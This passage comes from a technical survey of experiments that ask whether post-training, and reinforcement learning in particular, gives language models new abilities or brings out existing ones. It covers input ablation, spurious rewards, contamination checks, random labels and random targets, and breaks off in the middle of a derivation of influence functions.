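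Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing a new procedure as it forms, because the researchers know that the pre-training data did not contain it. The length limit makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The original model could not solve some problems partly because it lacked space, and with a longer limit it might have solved them in single steps. But it also failed more than a third of the easiest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts, although their ordinary solutions fitted within the limit.

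### Whether a combination is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues count a combination as a new skill if it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, and they compare this with theories of how people learn. A sceptic can reply that their model had already learned each function and probably how nested functions work, so training only made it apply this consistently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues interpret their own results in a way similar to the sceptic, classifying longer chains as an improvement of an existing strategy.

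A workable definition of a new skill has to include some combinations of known parts and exclude others. If it excluded them all, no proof would be new, because every proof combines known rules of inference. Including them all would mean that a model acquires a skill whenever it writes an unfamiliar sentence. Researchers can measure how far a combination extends beyond the training problems and how many attempts the base model would need to match it.

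By that standard, the string experiment includes both elicitation and acquisition. At Level 2, the starting model could solve many problems given enough attempts, and training made it reliable. At Level 5, the trained model solved some problems within 1,024 attempts that the starting model had failed to solve in the same number. No finite number of failed attempts can prove that the starting model could never solve them.

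The learned procedure was also less general than the phrase "learning to compose" suggests. The model scored 64% with two functions, which would correspond to 80% for each function if errors were independent. At that rate it would have scored 51% with three functions, but it scored 27%. Deeper nesting added difficulty beyond that of the individual functions, perhaps because some functions lengthen the string and make later steps harder.

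### From artificial tasks to natural ones

Artificial tasks have one right answer, a known list of components and a program that checks each step. A mathematics problem usually has several solutions, and two experts may divide the same solution into different steps. Qu notes that a score for component skills depends on how solutions are divided, so the method becomes less certain as tasks become more natural. Most of the models are also small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, although Ma and Anand included one with 32 billion.

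The central difficulty also occurs outside artificial tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick confirm in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that modern models can state each of two facts correctly and still fail a question that requires both. In a study they describe as preliminary, Park and colleagues also examined a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning to write formal proofs. It tended to write proofs that divide the work evenly rather than proofs that leave the hard part until last, which is consistent with the Countdown results.

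Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the simplification of logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid shortened solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024 attempts. It also applied the shortcuts to new variables and to one type of circuit that it had never had to simplify during training. The task was still artificial, and nobody outside the developer knows whether Qwen3's pre-training data included similar simplifications.

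Natural tasks probably differ from artificial ones mainly in how often the base model starts with no successes. Invented functions have no precedent in ordinary text, so a model may never combine two of them by chance. Common mathematical steps appear in many combinations in the millions of worked solutions a model is trained on, and a few partial precedents may be enough to produce the rare success that training can reward. Failures like those of Qu's two Qwen models may therefore be less common in mathematics than in artificial tasks. But the same precedents make it harder to show that a success in mathematics reflects new competence.

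*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on tasks that combine several skills also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills carries over less well to combined tasks. This gives developers a reason to train on combined tasks. For example, an agent that can search a database and update a calendar may still need practice on tasks where the search result determines what to enter in the calendar.

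## Withholding the input a skill should need

Researchers who invent a task know which skills it requires. For natural questions, they usually know only what information a correct answer should depend on, such as the X-ray or passage the question is about. In input ablation, they remove that information and measure how much of the model's score remains. The remaining score must come from something else, such as clues in the wording, general knowledge, or memory of the benchmark (some models can complete a benchmark's questions when shown only the beginning).

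When post-training raises a model's score on questions about images, the model may have become better at reading images or just at guessing answers from the text. Most recent studies test models that accept images, because an image is easy to remove without changing the question.

### What survives without the evidence

The method predates today's models. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018, several research groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers still did much better than chance, partly because the people who wrote the contradictions had favoured words such as "nobody" and "never". Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models could also answer questions about pictures from the wording alone, as Singla, Garg and colleagues recount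 in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

The options in a multiple-choice test can also contain clues to the answer. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images, built from material that biologists had written. When a language model wrote the wrong options from a standard prompt, many were vague or biologically implausible, and GPT-4o scored 85.1% with the images and 82.7% without them. The researchers then had language models rewrite the questions to remove such clues. On the final version, OpenAI's o1 scored 52.8% with the full input, 49.2% without the images and 37.7% with only the options. Random guessing would score 22.0%.

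Models often keep most of their accuracy on image benchmarks when the images are withheld. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and calls the result the mirage score. This score was above 50% for every combination of frontier model and benchmark in the study, which means the images always added less accuracy than the model had without them.

This ratio can be misleading on multiple-choice tests because it counts lucky guesses as surviving skill. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies:

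corrected retention = (accuracy without the image − c) / (accuracy with the image − c).

One comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it scored 49.3% with the image and 40.9% without it. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, it scored 46.5% and 39.4%. The model therefore kept 83% of its BLINK score and 85% of its MathVerse score without the image. But chance alone gives 37.7% on BLINK and 26.0% on MathVerse, and subtracting chance from each score lowers these shares to 27% and 66%. Without the image, the model did little better than chance on BLINK but kept most of its advantage over chance on MathVerse.

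Some benchmarks use unusual scenes to prevent guessing, so that the correct answer contradicts what a model would expect from the text. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that models could still answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks of this kind without the image. Some of these answers were luck. Models got others right because the question hinted at something odd, such as "what is unusual in this image?", or because they already expected the unusual answer.

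### Before and after training

To study learning, researchers can run the test before and after post-training. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Input | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and image | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Question only | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

The model improved by 15 points without the image, so up to 15 of the 20 points it gained with the image could have come from guessing. The actual share could be smaller, because the two gains may involve different questions. Suppose there are 100 questions, and the model also solves with the image every question it can guess without it. Before training, it solved 45 questions with the image, 35 of which it could also guess. Training then made 15 more questions guessable. If those included the ten it could previously solve only with the image, just five of the 20 newly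 solved questions are guessable. Guessing could therefore account for anywhere from five to 15 points of the gain. Narrowing that range would require results for each question, not just totals.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR on PMC-VQA, a dataset of medical images and questions. Both models received 100 medical questions from each of four benchmarks, with the correct image, a plain grey image, or an image from another question in the same benchmark.

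| PMC-VQA questions | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| Grey image | 29% | 48% | 19 points |
| Another question's image | 25% | 44% | 19 points |

The gain without a useful image is larger than the gain with the correct image, so it cannot be a share of that gain. It suggests the model had learned a great deal about how PMC-VQA's questions and answers go together. The other three benchmarks support this interpretation, because the model had not trained on them and its score with grey images did not rise on any of them. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% with the correct image and stayed at 44% with a grey one. With only 100 questions per benchmark, gains of seven or nine points could be chance, but a 19-point gain is harder to attribute to chance.

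Singla and colleagues studied both image removal and reward training, but did not combine them in this way. They collected 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each, ranging from a harder version of the original question to one written from the image alone. Six open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. Without the image, they answered 1–10% of the new questions correctly. They then trained a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO on each type of question separately. On 100 held-out images, its accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points, depending on the question type. On 200 questions from other sources, its accuracy rose from 40.9% to up to 58.4%.

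Singla and colleagues conclude that reward training reduced the model's reliance on text, but they tested the trained model only with images, so they did not measure that change directly. The other six models' low scores show that the questions are hard to guess, so better guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the model could have improved at reasoning, or at formatting its answers as required, without relying on the image any more than before. The researchers acknowledge that formatting may explain part of the gain on the held-out images.

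### Needing an image and learning from images

Removing the image from the test shows whether the trained model needs it to answer, but not whether the model learned anything from the images in its training. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues also removed images during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems from the Geometry3K dataset, with three runs in each of four conditions. The problems came with their real diagrams, with text derived from the diagrams, with plain grey rectangles, or with nothing. The untrained model scored 17.5% on the test problems with diagrams and 6.8% without them.

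| What accompanied the training problems | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Text derived from the diagrams | 17.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Grey rectangles | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |

Models that saw no diagrams during reward training still made more than half of the 23.8-point gain when they had diagrams at test time, although the first row alone would suggest that at least 20 of those points reflect better use of diagrams. With a larger model of seven billion parameters, training on grey rectangles recovered 78% of the gain. So a gain that disappears when the image is removed at test time may still owe little to the images in training.

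Better formatting does not explain these results, because training without diagrams still produced just over half of the gain on the 497 test problems where the untrained model had already given a recognizable answer. The models may have become better at geometry, or at using what they read from a diagram. Either way, their ability to read diagrams must have come from earlier training, because the reward training contained no diagrams.

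This control takes much more compute than the usual ablation because every comparison requires a second training run. It also tests only the stage of training in which the researchers withheld the images. A model that improves without images has drawn on visual skills from an earlier stage, but the control does not show which one.

### Why a correct guess does not mean the image went unused

A model that can guess an answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. Burgess and colleagues make this argument in defence of their benchmark, on which o1 lost only 3.6 points when they removed the images. They give the example "what color is the grass?" A model without the picture will guess green and often be right, but the question still requires looking because the grass in the picture could be brown. By contrast, "what color is the green grass?" gives the answer away, and a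 model can reject a wrong option such as pink without seeing anything.

They also point out that the no-image score concerns only the questions models can already answer. About half of the benchmark remained unsolved, and those questions may depend most on the image. Three biomedical experts reviewed 30 wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed half of them mainly to misreading the image.

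These arguments are a better defense of the questions than of the models' scores. Half of a benchmark's questions may require careful looking and remain unsolved, while models earn most of their points on the other half by guessing. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how many of the correct blind answers were reasonable guesses and how many came from flaws in the questions.

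To find out whether a model uses the image, researchers need cases where its guess without the image is wrong. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose, with 4,500 questions about scenes that are unusual but possible. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct result is 114, and the question asks what he wrote. Each model first answers without the image. If that answer is wrong, the researchers show it the image and record whether it repeats the answer. They call the share of repeated answers the prior adherence rate.

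The share of wrong guesses that models kept after seeing an image that contradicted them ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 72% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, which has half a billion parameters. This supports the objection, since a model can have a strong expectation and still give it up when the image contradicts it. The results also show that models don't do this reliably.

Ma and colleagues' training experiments show why researchers should retest a model without the image after training. A method labelled Post-hoc reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's prior adherence rate from 42.7% to 32.1%. But the number of questions the model answered correctly without the image rose from 147 to 385, which suggests that it had partly learned to expect unusual answers. Ma and colleagues' own method lowered the rate less, to 35.1%, but raised the number of correct blind answers only to 154. They leave out questions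 a model can answer blind when they calculate its prior adherence rate and accuracy, so those 385 questions did not inflate Post-hoc's results.

### When a missing input causes confusion

Blanking the image can also make a model look more dependent on it than it is. A grey rectangle, or a question about a missing picture, may be unlike anything in the model's training. The model's score may then fall sharply because the unfamiliar input disrupts its behaviour, even if the question's wording contains enough clues for a good guess.

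The benchmark in *Causal Spatial* (2026) shows a scene and asks what would happen if an object moved, such as whether a toy car would hit a vase. The paper tested four models with the full input and in four degraded conditions. Every model could choose "Not sure", which counted as wrong.

| What the model received | Correct | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | 45–52% | not given for this comparison |
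| Text without the image | 10–18% | 27–65% |
| Image without the question | 26–35% | 4–17% |
| Answer options only | 2–14% | 65–91% |
| Generic task description in place of the question | 1–6% | 68–96% |

The paper finds no evidence of shortcuts in these results. But without the image, the models scored below the 28.6% expected from random guessing, partly because they often declined to guess. Declining is reasonable when the image is missing, but it hides whatever the models could have inferred from the text.

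Abstention is probably not the only reason. When the models chose an answer other than "not sure" without the image, they were right 24–28% of the time. Random guessing among those other answers would be right about 44% of the time, given the benchmark's mix of questions with three, four and five options. The models may have had a default answer that was usually wrong, for example. Removing the "not sure" option would make the test better at detecting shortcuts, but models could still default to wrong answers.

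Models differ in how they react to a missing image. When Ye and colleagues replaced the images in one of their tests with grey ones, the models gave default responses that were not among the possible answers. The models in *MIRAGE* described images they had not received and reasoned from those descriptions. Some of the low scores without the image in the study by Singla and colleagues may come from replies that no picture was attached, which a judge would mark as wrong.

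The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 avoided this problem because researchers trained them on hypotheses alone, so the partial input matched their training data. Training a separate model on partial inputs is therefore a better way to find out how much information those inputs contain. However, it measures what a model could learn from the clues, and the model under study may never have learned to use them.

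### Swapping in another input

A more direct test of dependence is to replace the input image with a different valid one. The model still receives an ordinary image, so it is less likely to behave strangely. If its answer depends on the image, the answer should change when the relevant part of the image changes.

Zafar and colleagues swapped in images from other questions and recorded how much accuracy fell and how often the answer changed. On VQA-RAD, after reward training on images, the swap lowered the model's accuracy by 17 percentage points instead of nine, but changed only 29% of its answers instead of 43%.

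Zafar and colleagues take the lower rate of answer changes as evidence that training had weakened the model's use of images. Training may instead have removed answer changes that were not useful. A model that switches from one wrong answer to another when the image changes is sensitive to the image, but this does not help it answer correctly. After training, the model changed its answers less often, but a larger share of those changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, as one would expect if the model had been using the correct image.

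Random swaps have two further weaknesses. The new image may have the same correct answer as the old one, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the image. The new image may also be unsuitable for the question. In one case, a chest X-ray replaced an abdominal scan in a question about whether the liver was normal. One trained model replied that a chest X-ray could not show this, while another noted the same problem but still called the liver normal. Such mismatches bring back some of the confusion that swapping was meant to avoid.

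Ye and colleagues avoided both weaknesses by drawing pairs of images that differ in one relevant fact. In one pair, each image shows eight labelled points on a grid, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is at (−1, −1) in the first image and (6, −1) in the second, so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6. The question and the other points stay the same. A model earns credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so one that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero.

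In tests with such pairs, accuracy at reading a value from a marked place in a plot rose by 14.3 points after Geometry3K training with real diagrams and by 13.8 points after training with grey rectangles. Accuracy at finding a named point and reading its coordinate barely changed with real diagrams and fell slightly with grey rectangles. In two longer runs, which also trained the part of the model that processes images, the Geometry3K score rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while the score for finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%, a loss of visual skill that the Geometry3K score did not reveal.

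The researchers then trained the seven-billion-parameter model on coordinate questions that required it to find the right point. On scenes with 20 points, more than in any training scene, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. It fell to zero when they replaced the test images with grey ones. In a shorter comparison, models trained on grey images gained almost nothing, even when tested with real images. This was expected because the untrained model could guess only 0.3% of the answers without the image, which left almost no correct attempts to reward. When the training prompts included both the image and a caption that contained the answer, accuracy rose by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points for the image alone.

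These controls are strong evidence that the model learned from the images, but they don't show that it acquired a new ability. Before training the model, Ye and colleagues sampled 16 of its answers to each training question. For about 93% of the questions, the samples included both correct and incorrect answers, and the image raised the success rate. By Li and Liu's definitions, finding the right point on those questions was already in the starting model's accessible support within 16 attempts. Training on images then made the model far more reliable at finding it.

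## Scrambling the training signal

Ye and colleagues withheld the diagrams from training and still saw more than half of the improvement. Researchers can test feedback in a similar way by keeping the questions and making the rewards or answers meaningless. If a model improves as much as it would have with real feedback, the feedback did not teach it the skill, and the model probably had the skill already.

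Researchers have scrambled rewards in reinforcement learning and labels in prompts. Others have instead trained models towards random targets that no earlier training could have prepared them for, so a model that hits these targets must have learned something from the new training.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using a different reward in each run. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

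| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any final answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating it. This feedback is misleading, but it still carries some information. Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong answers are close to the right one, and that the model still has to produce an answer the checker can read.

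The coin toss is the cleaner test because it is unrelated to the answer. GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, so if most rewarded answers are correct, most penalized ones are too. The coin toss's success therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct.

The result did not hold for other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse with meaningless rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. The researchers looked for an explanation in how the models behaved before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

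Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. So part of the gain from coin-toss training, though probably not all of it, came from Qwen's existing habit of using code, which happened to suit it. If accuracy had stayed the same both on answers with code and on answers without it, the shift to code would have added about ten points, roughly half the actual gain.

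The starting score may also have been too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template, a fixed wrapper for conversations, made the base model much less accurate. Reinforcement learning then mostly restored the score the model had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the researchers who ran the random-reward study, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from a nonsensical "spurious prompt", with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require a larger gain than ordinary prompting achieves without training.

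### Questions the model had seen before

Qwen may also have memorized the test. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models only the beginning of each question. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word (the question is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

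The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the model, Qwen answered 2% correctly. Some questions have predictable endings, but Llama's low scores suggest that this accounts for little of Qwen's success. A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model did not train on a question, since it may have seen a reworded version and be unable to recite the original.

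If random rewards work by bringing back memorized answers, they should stop working on new problems. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random, each with a fixed number of steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Because the answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, they gave partial credit for a near miss:

reward = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

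where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For one of their problems the answer is 8586.000365, so a reply of 8586 would earn about 0.9998.

With this reward, the model improved steadily on both five-step and ten-step problems, and passed the best score the starting model had reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers and penalized right ones, performance collapsed.

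Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains. But their new problems involve long decimal arithmetic, which gives a model less opportunity than MATH-500 does to improve by changing its format or approach. Random rewards could therefore fail on these problems even if memory had played no part in the MATH-500 gains. Beating a base model's best of 16 attempts is also a modest test of new ability, since other studies sample the base model hundreds or thousands of times.

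Later experiments found gains that memorization cannot explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated word problems and found that random rewards still raised the score of one version of OLMo-2 by an average of 26.8 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a small gain on LiveMathBench, where Qwen showed no sign of having memorized the questions. Accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that training improved the format of the answers or brought out an ability the model already had.

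### How a coin toss can change a model

Random rewards push each answer up or down with equal probability, so on average the pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. The usual limit is 20% in either direction, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before clipping takes effect. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. With random rewards, clipping produces an average upward push below the lower limit and a downward push above the upper one. A very likely token never gets the downward push because its probability can't exceed 1, so training tends to make likely tokens even more likely.

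This would explain why random rewards strengthened Qwen's existing habits. When the researchers turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary updates point in random directions and largely cancel, whereas a small bias can accumulate. The training runs are better evidence, but both groups found that results without clipping varied a lot from run to run.

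Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is how strong the model is on the training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, improved under random rewards from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although ordinary Llama models do not. Their explanation starts from the advantage that correct rewards would give to the right answers in a group. If c of G answers are correct, random rewards destroy an average of

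c(G − c)/G

of that advantage. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This fits their finding that training is smoother for strong models. But the formula gives the same 1.75 when only two answers are correct, and in every case the average loss equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given. The formula can therefore explain why random rewards disrupt a strong model less, but not why they improve it.

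Mao and colleagues showed that the model's own state affects how much it gains, even when the training material is identical. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training, which solved 2.5% of their problems, and one from five billion tokens into mid-training, which solved 13.5%. Both versions then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The quality of the answers made a difference, but so did something the later model had learned during mid-training.

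Yan and colleagues looked for a memory mechanism inside Qwen. As training with wrong rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the questions and answers taken together. Llama and OLMo showed no such split. The researchers could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling certain neurons in the middle layers up or down. However, they counted every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which would include any that the model had learned to solve properly.

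*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the dispute over clipping, contamination and model strength as unresolved, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models. More than one of these explanations may be right, since Qwen had a useful habit, had memorized questions and was given an unsuitable template on MATH-500.

### Comparing random with correct rewards

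When random rewards improve a model's score, the model could reach that score without being told which answers were right. This is good evidence of elicitation for that model on that task, but correct rewards may still improve the score further.

OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training is a clear counterexample. In the main experiment by Mao and colleagues, where the model trained on its own fresh answers, random rewards raised its accuracy by 4.3 points on average and correct rewards by 79.5. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Correct rewards also seemed to work differently. Under them, Shao and colleagues saw the share of answers with code rise and then fall as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary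 language.

A skill that appears only with correct rewards is not necessarily new either. The model may already have the skill but rarely succeed, and rewards assigned by coin toss can't select those rare successes because they don't identify which attempts succeeded. If OLMo-2 had a 2.5% chance of solving every problem, the reweighting formula with β = 0.2 would raise it to 79% without adding any new behaviour, close to the 82% it actually reached. Similarly, the 7.7-point difference between Qwen's two results doesn't measure how much it learned, because correct rewards may elicit the same skill more efficiently.

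Random-reward results are also unstable, so the average over many runs matters more than the best one. At the checkpoint where OLMo-2 gained an average of 26.8 points, four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and those four account for most of the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three. Reporting the best run also means using information about correctness again, since someone has to check the answers to know which run was best.

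The same caution applies to a result from Mao and colleagues, who replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, no run rose above 23%. The instruction alone was apparently enough to prompt useful behaviour, which some runs then happened to reinforce.

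### Random labels in prompts

A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A prompt for sentiment classification might list several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabelled one. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the labels in such prompts with random ones. Accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, for 12 models including GPT-3. It depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

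The models evidently recognized a familiar task and applied what they already knew, rather than working out from the examples which reviews were positive. In 2023, Pan and colleagues called this "task recognition" and distinguished it from "task learning", in which a model infers a new rule from the examples. They separated the two by comparing three kinds of label. With random labels, a model can only recognize the task. Arbitrary symbols, used consistently, remove the hint in the words "positive" and "negative", so the model has to learn what each symbol stands for. Correct labels allow both recognition and learning. Larger models and more examples improved task learning but did not improve recognition much.

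In 2023, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that good reviews counted as negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal, while large ones could follow it. Min and colleagues' finding therefore holds for certain models and familiar tasks, and is not a general limit on what models can learn from a prompt.

Even when the labels are consistent symbols, a model can recognize a familiar distinction, because the reviews divide by sentiment. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used a stricter control. Llama 3.1 models received short descriptions of actions, with labels computed from a model's own internal activity. When the labels roughly followed whether an action was unethical, the models predicted the labels of new descriptions well above chance. The researchers then shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the classifier that computed the prompt's labels.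 The resulting rule was consistent but arbitrary, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

The models had recognized an ethical category and could not learn the arbitrary rule instead. But that rule may have been too complicated for anyone to infer from the examples in one prompt, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. The result shows that task recognition can still be mistaken for something more impressive, in this case a model's awareness of its own internal states, but it doesn't establish a limit on task learning in the strongest current models.

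Scrambling feedback in a prompt also gives mixed results. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered a question repeatedly and received a reward message after each attempt. Messages based on the majority answer worked best, but spurious ones still beat the plain baseline. The paper's explanation is that the model keeps getting hard questions wrong, so a spurious message that it is wrong is usually true, which means scrambled feedback can be informative by accident.

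### Random targets

When a model succeeds despite training on scrambled rewards or labels, its success points to what it already had. Success with randomly chosen targets instead points to what the new training taught it. If researchers pick a preference at random and the model then acts on it in new situations, its earlier training cannot have supplied that preference. The targets have to follow a rule that extends to new cases, because a model that memorized a separate coin toss for each example would learn nothing it could apply elsewhere.

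Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a flat. The options in each decision differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher total,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

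where w is a weight and x is the option's normalized value on that attribute. Suppose that Macbeth's weights were 80 for light and −60 for ceiling height. A flat scoring 0.5 for light and 0.9 for height would total −14, and one scoring 0.4 and 0.2 would total 20, so he would take the darker flat with the lower ceiling.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. None of these examples mentioned the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated with the random targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

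Common sense could not have produced this result, because the characters were as likely to want a dark flat as a bright one. Guesses unrelated to the 500 random weights would have a correlation with them between about −0.09 and 0.09 in 95% of cases. The test choices were also new, so the models had not just memorized their examples. Few other tests rule out prior knowledge as thoroughly, and doubts about contamination do not apply.

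The models learned something narrower than a new ability. Before training, they could presumably already compare options by weighing attributes, and they might have followed Macbeth's weights if a prompt had listed them. Training supplied the particular weights, which were new information to use in a familiar procedure. Random targets can therefore prove that a model learned something, but showing that it learned a new procedure would require a different test, such as the artificial rewriting tasks in which Abdulsalam and colleagues observed shortcuts forming.

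Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They compared these reports with the weights the models had learned, not with the targets.

| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Models also fine-tuned on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the reports in the second were not informed guesses about what people usually like. The models also gave each report in a separate conversation from the choices, so they could not work out the weights by looking back at their decisions. For the third row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half.

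How the models produce these reports is still unclear. They might examine the process that drives their choices, or fine-tuning on those choices might also have stored a description of the preference, which they repeat when asked, as they would a fact about someone else. Plunkett and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Singh and colleagues also note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a decision as it takes place.

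Training the models to report accurately also improved their reports for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these preferences were the models' own assumptions about what each character would like, so common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports. The improvement may also partly reflect better use of the reporting scale. Without random targets, the experiment cannot separate that from better self-knowledge.

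## Tracing outputs to training data with influence functions

Plunkett and colleagues knew which training examples had given Macbeth his preferences, because they had made the examples themselves. The source of an ordinary ability, such as calculating the slope of a line, could be anywhere in trillions of tokens of pre-training text, or in the post-training data. The most direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see what it can no longer do, but repeating that for millions of documents would take too much compute. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, by calculating how one of the finished model's outputs would change if a particular training example had been given slightly more or less weight.

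### Deriving the formula

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to minimize the average loss over N examples, where the loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. Let J(θ) be this average and θ* the weights that minimize it. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

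J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

Close to θ*, the gradient of J is approximately H(θ − θ*). H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in each direction. Substituting this, and taking the other gradient at θ*, gives

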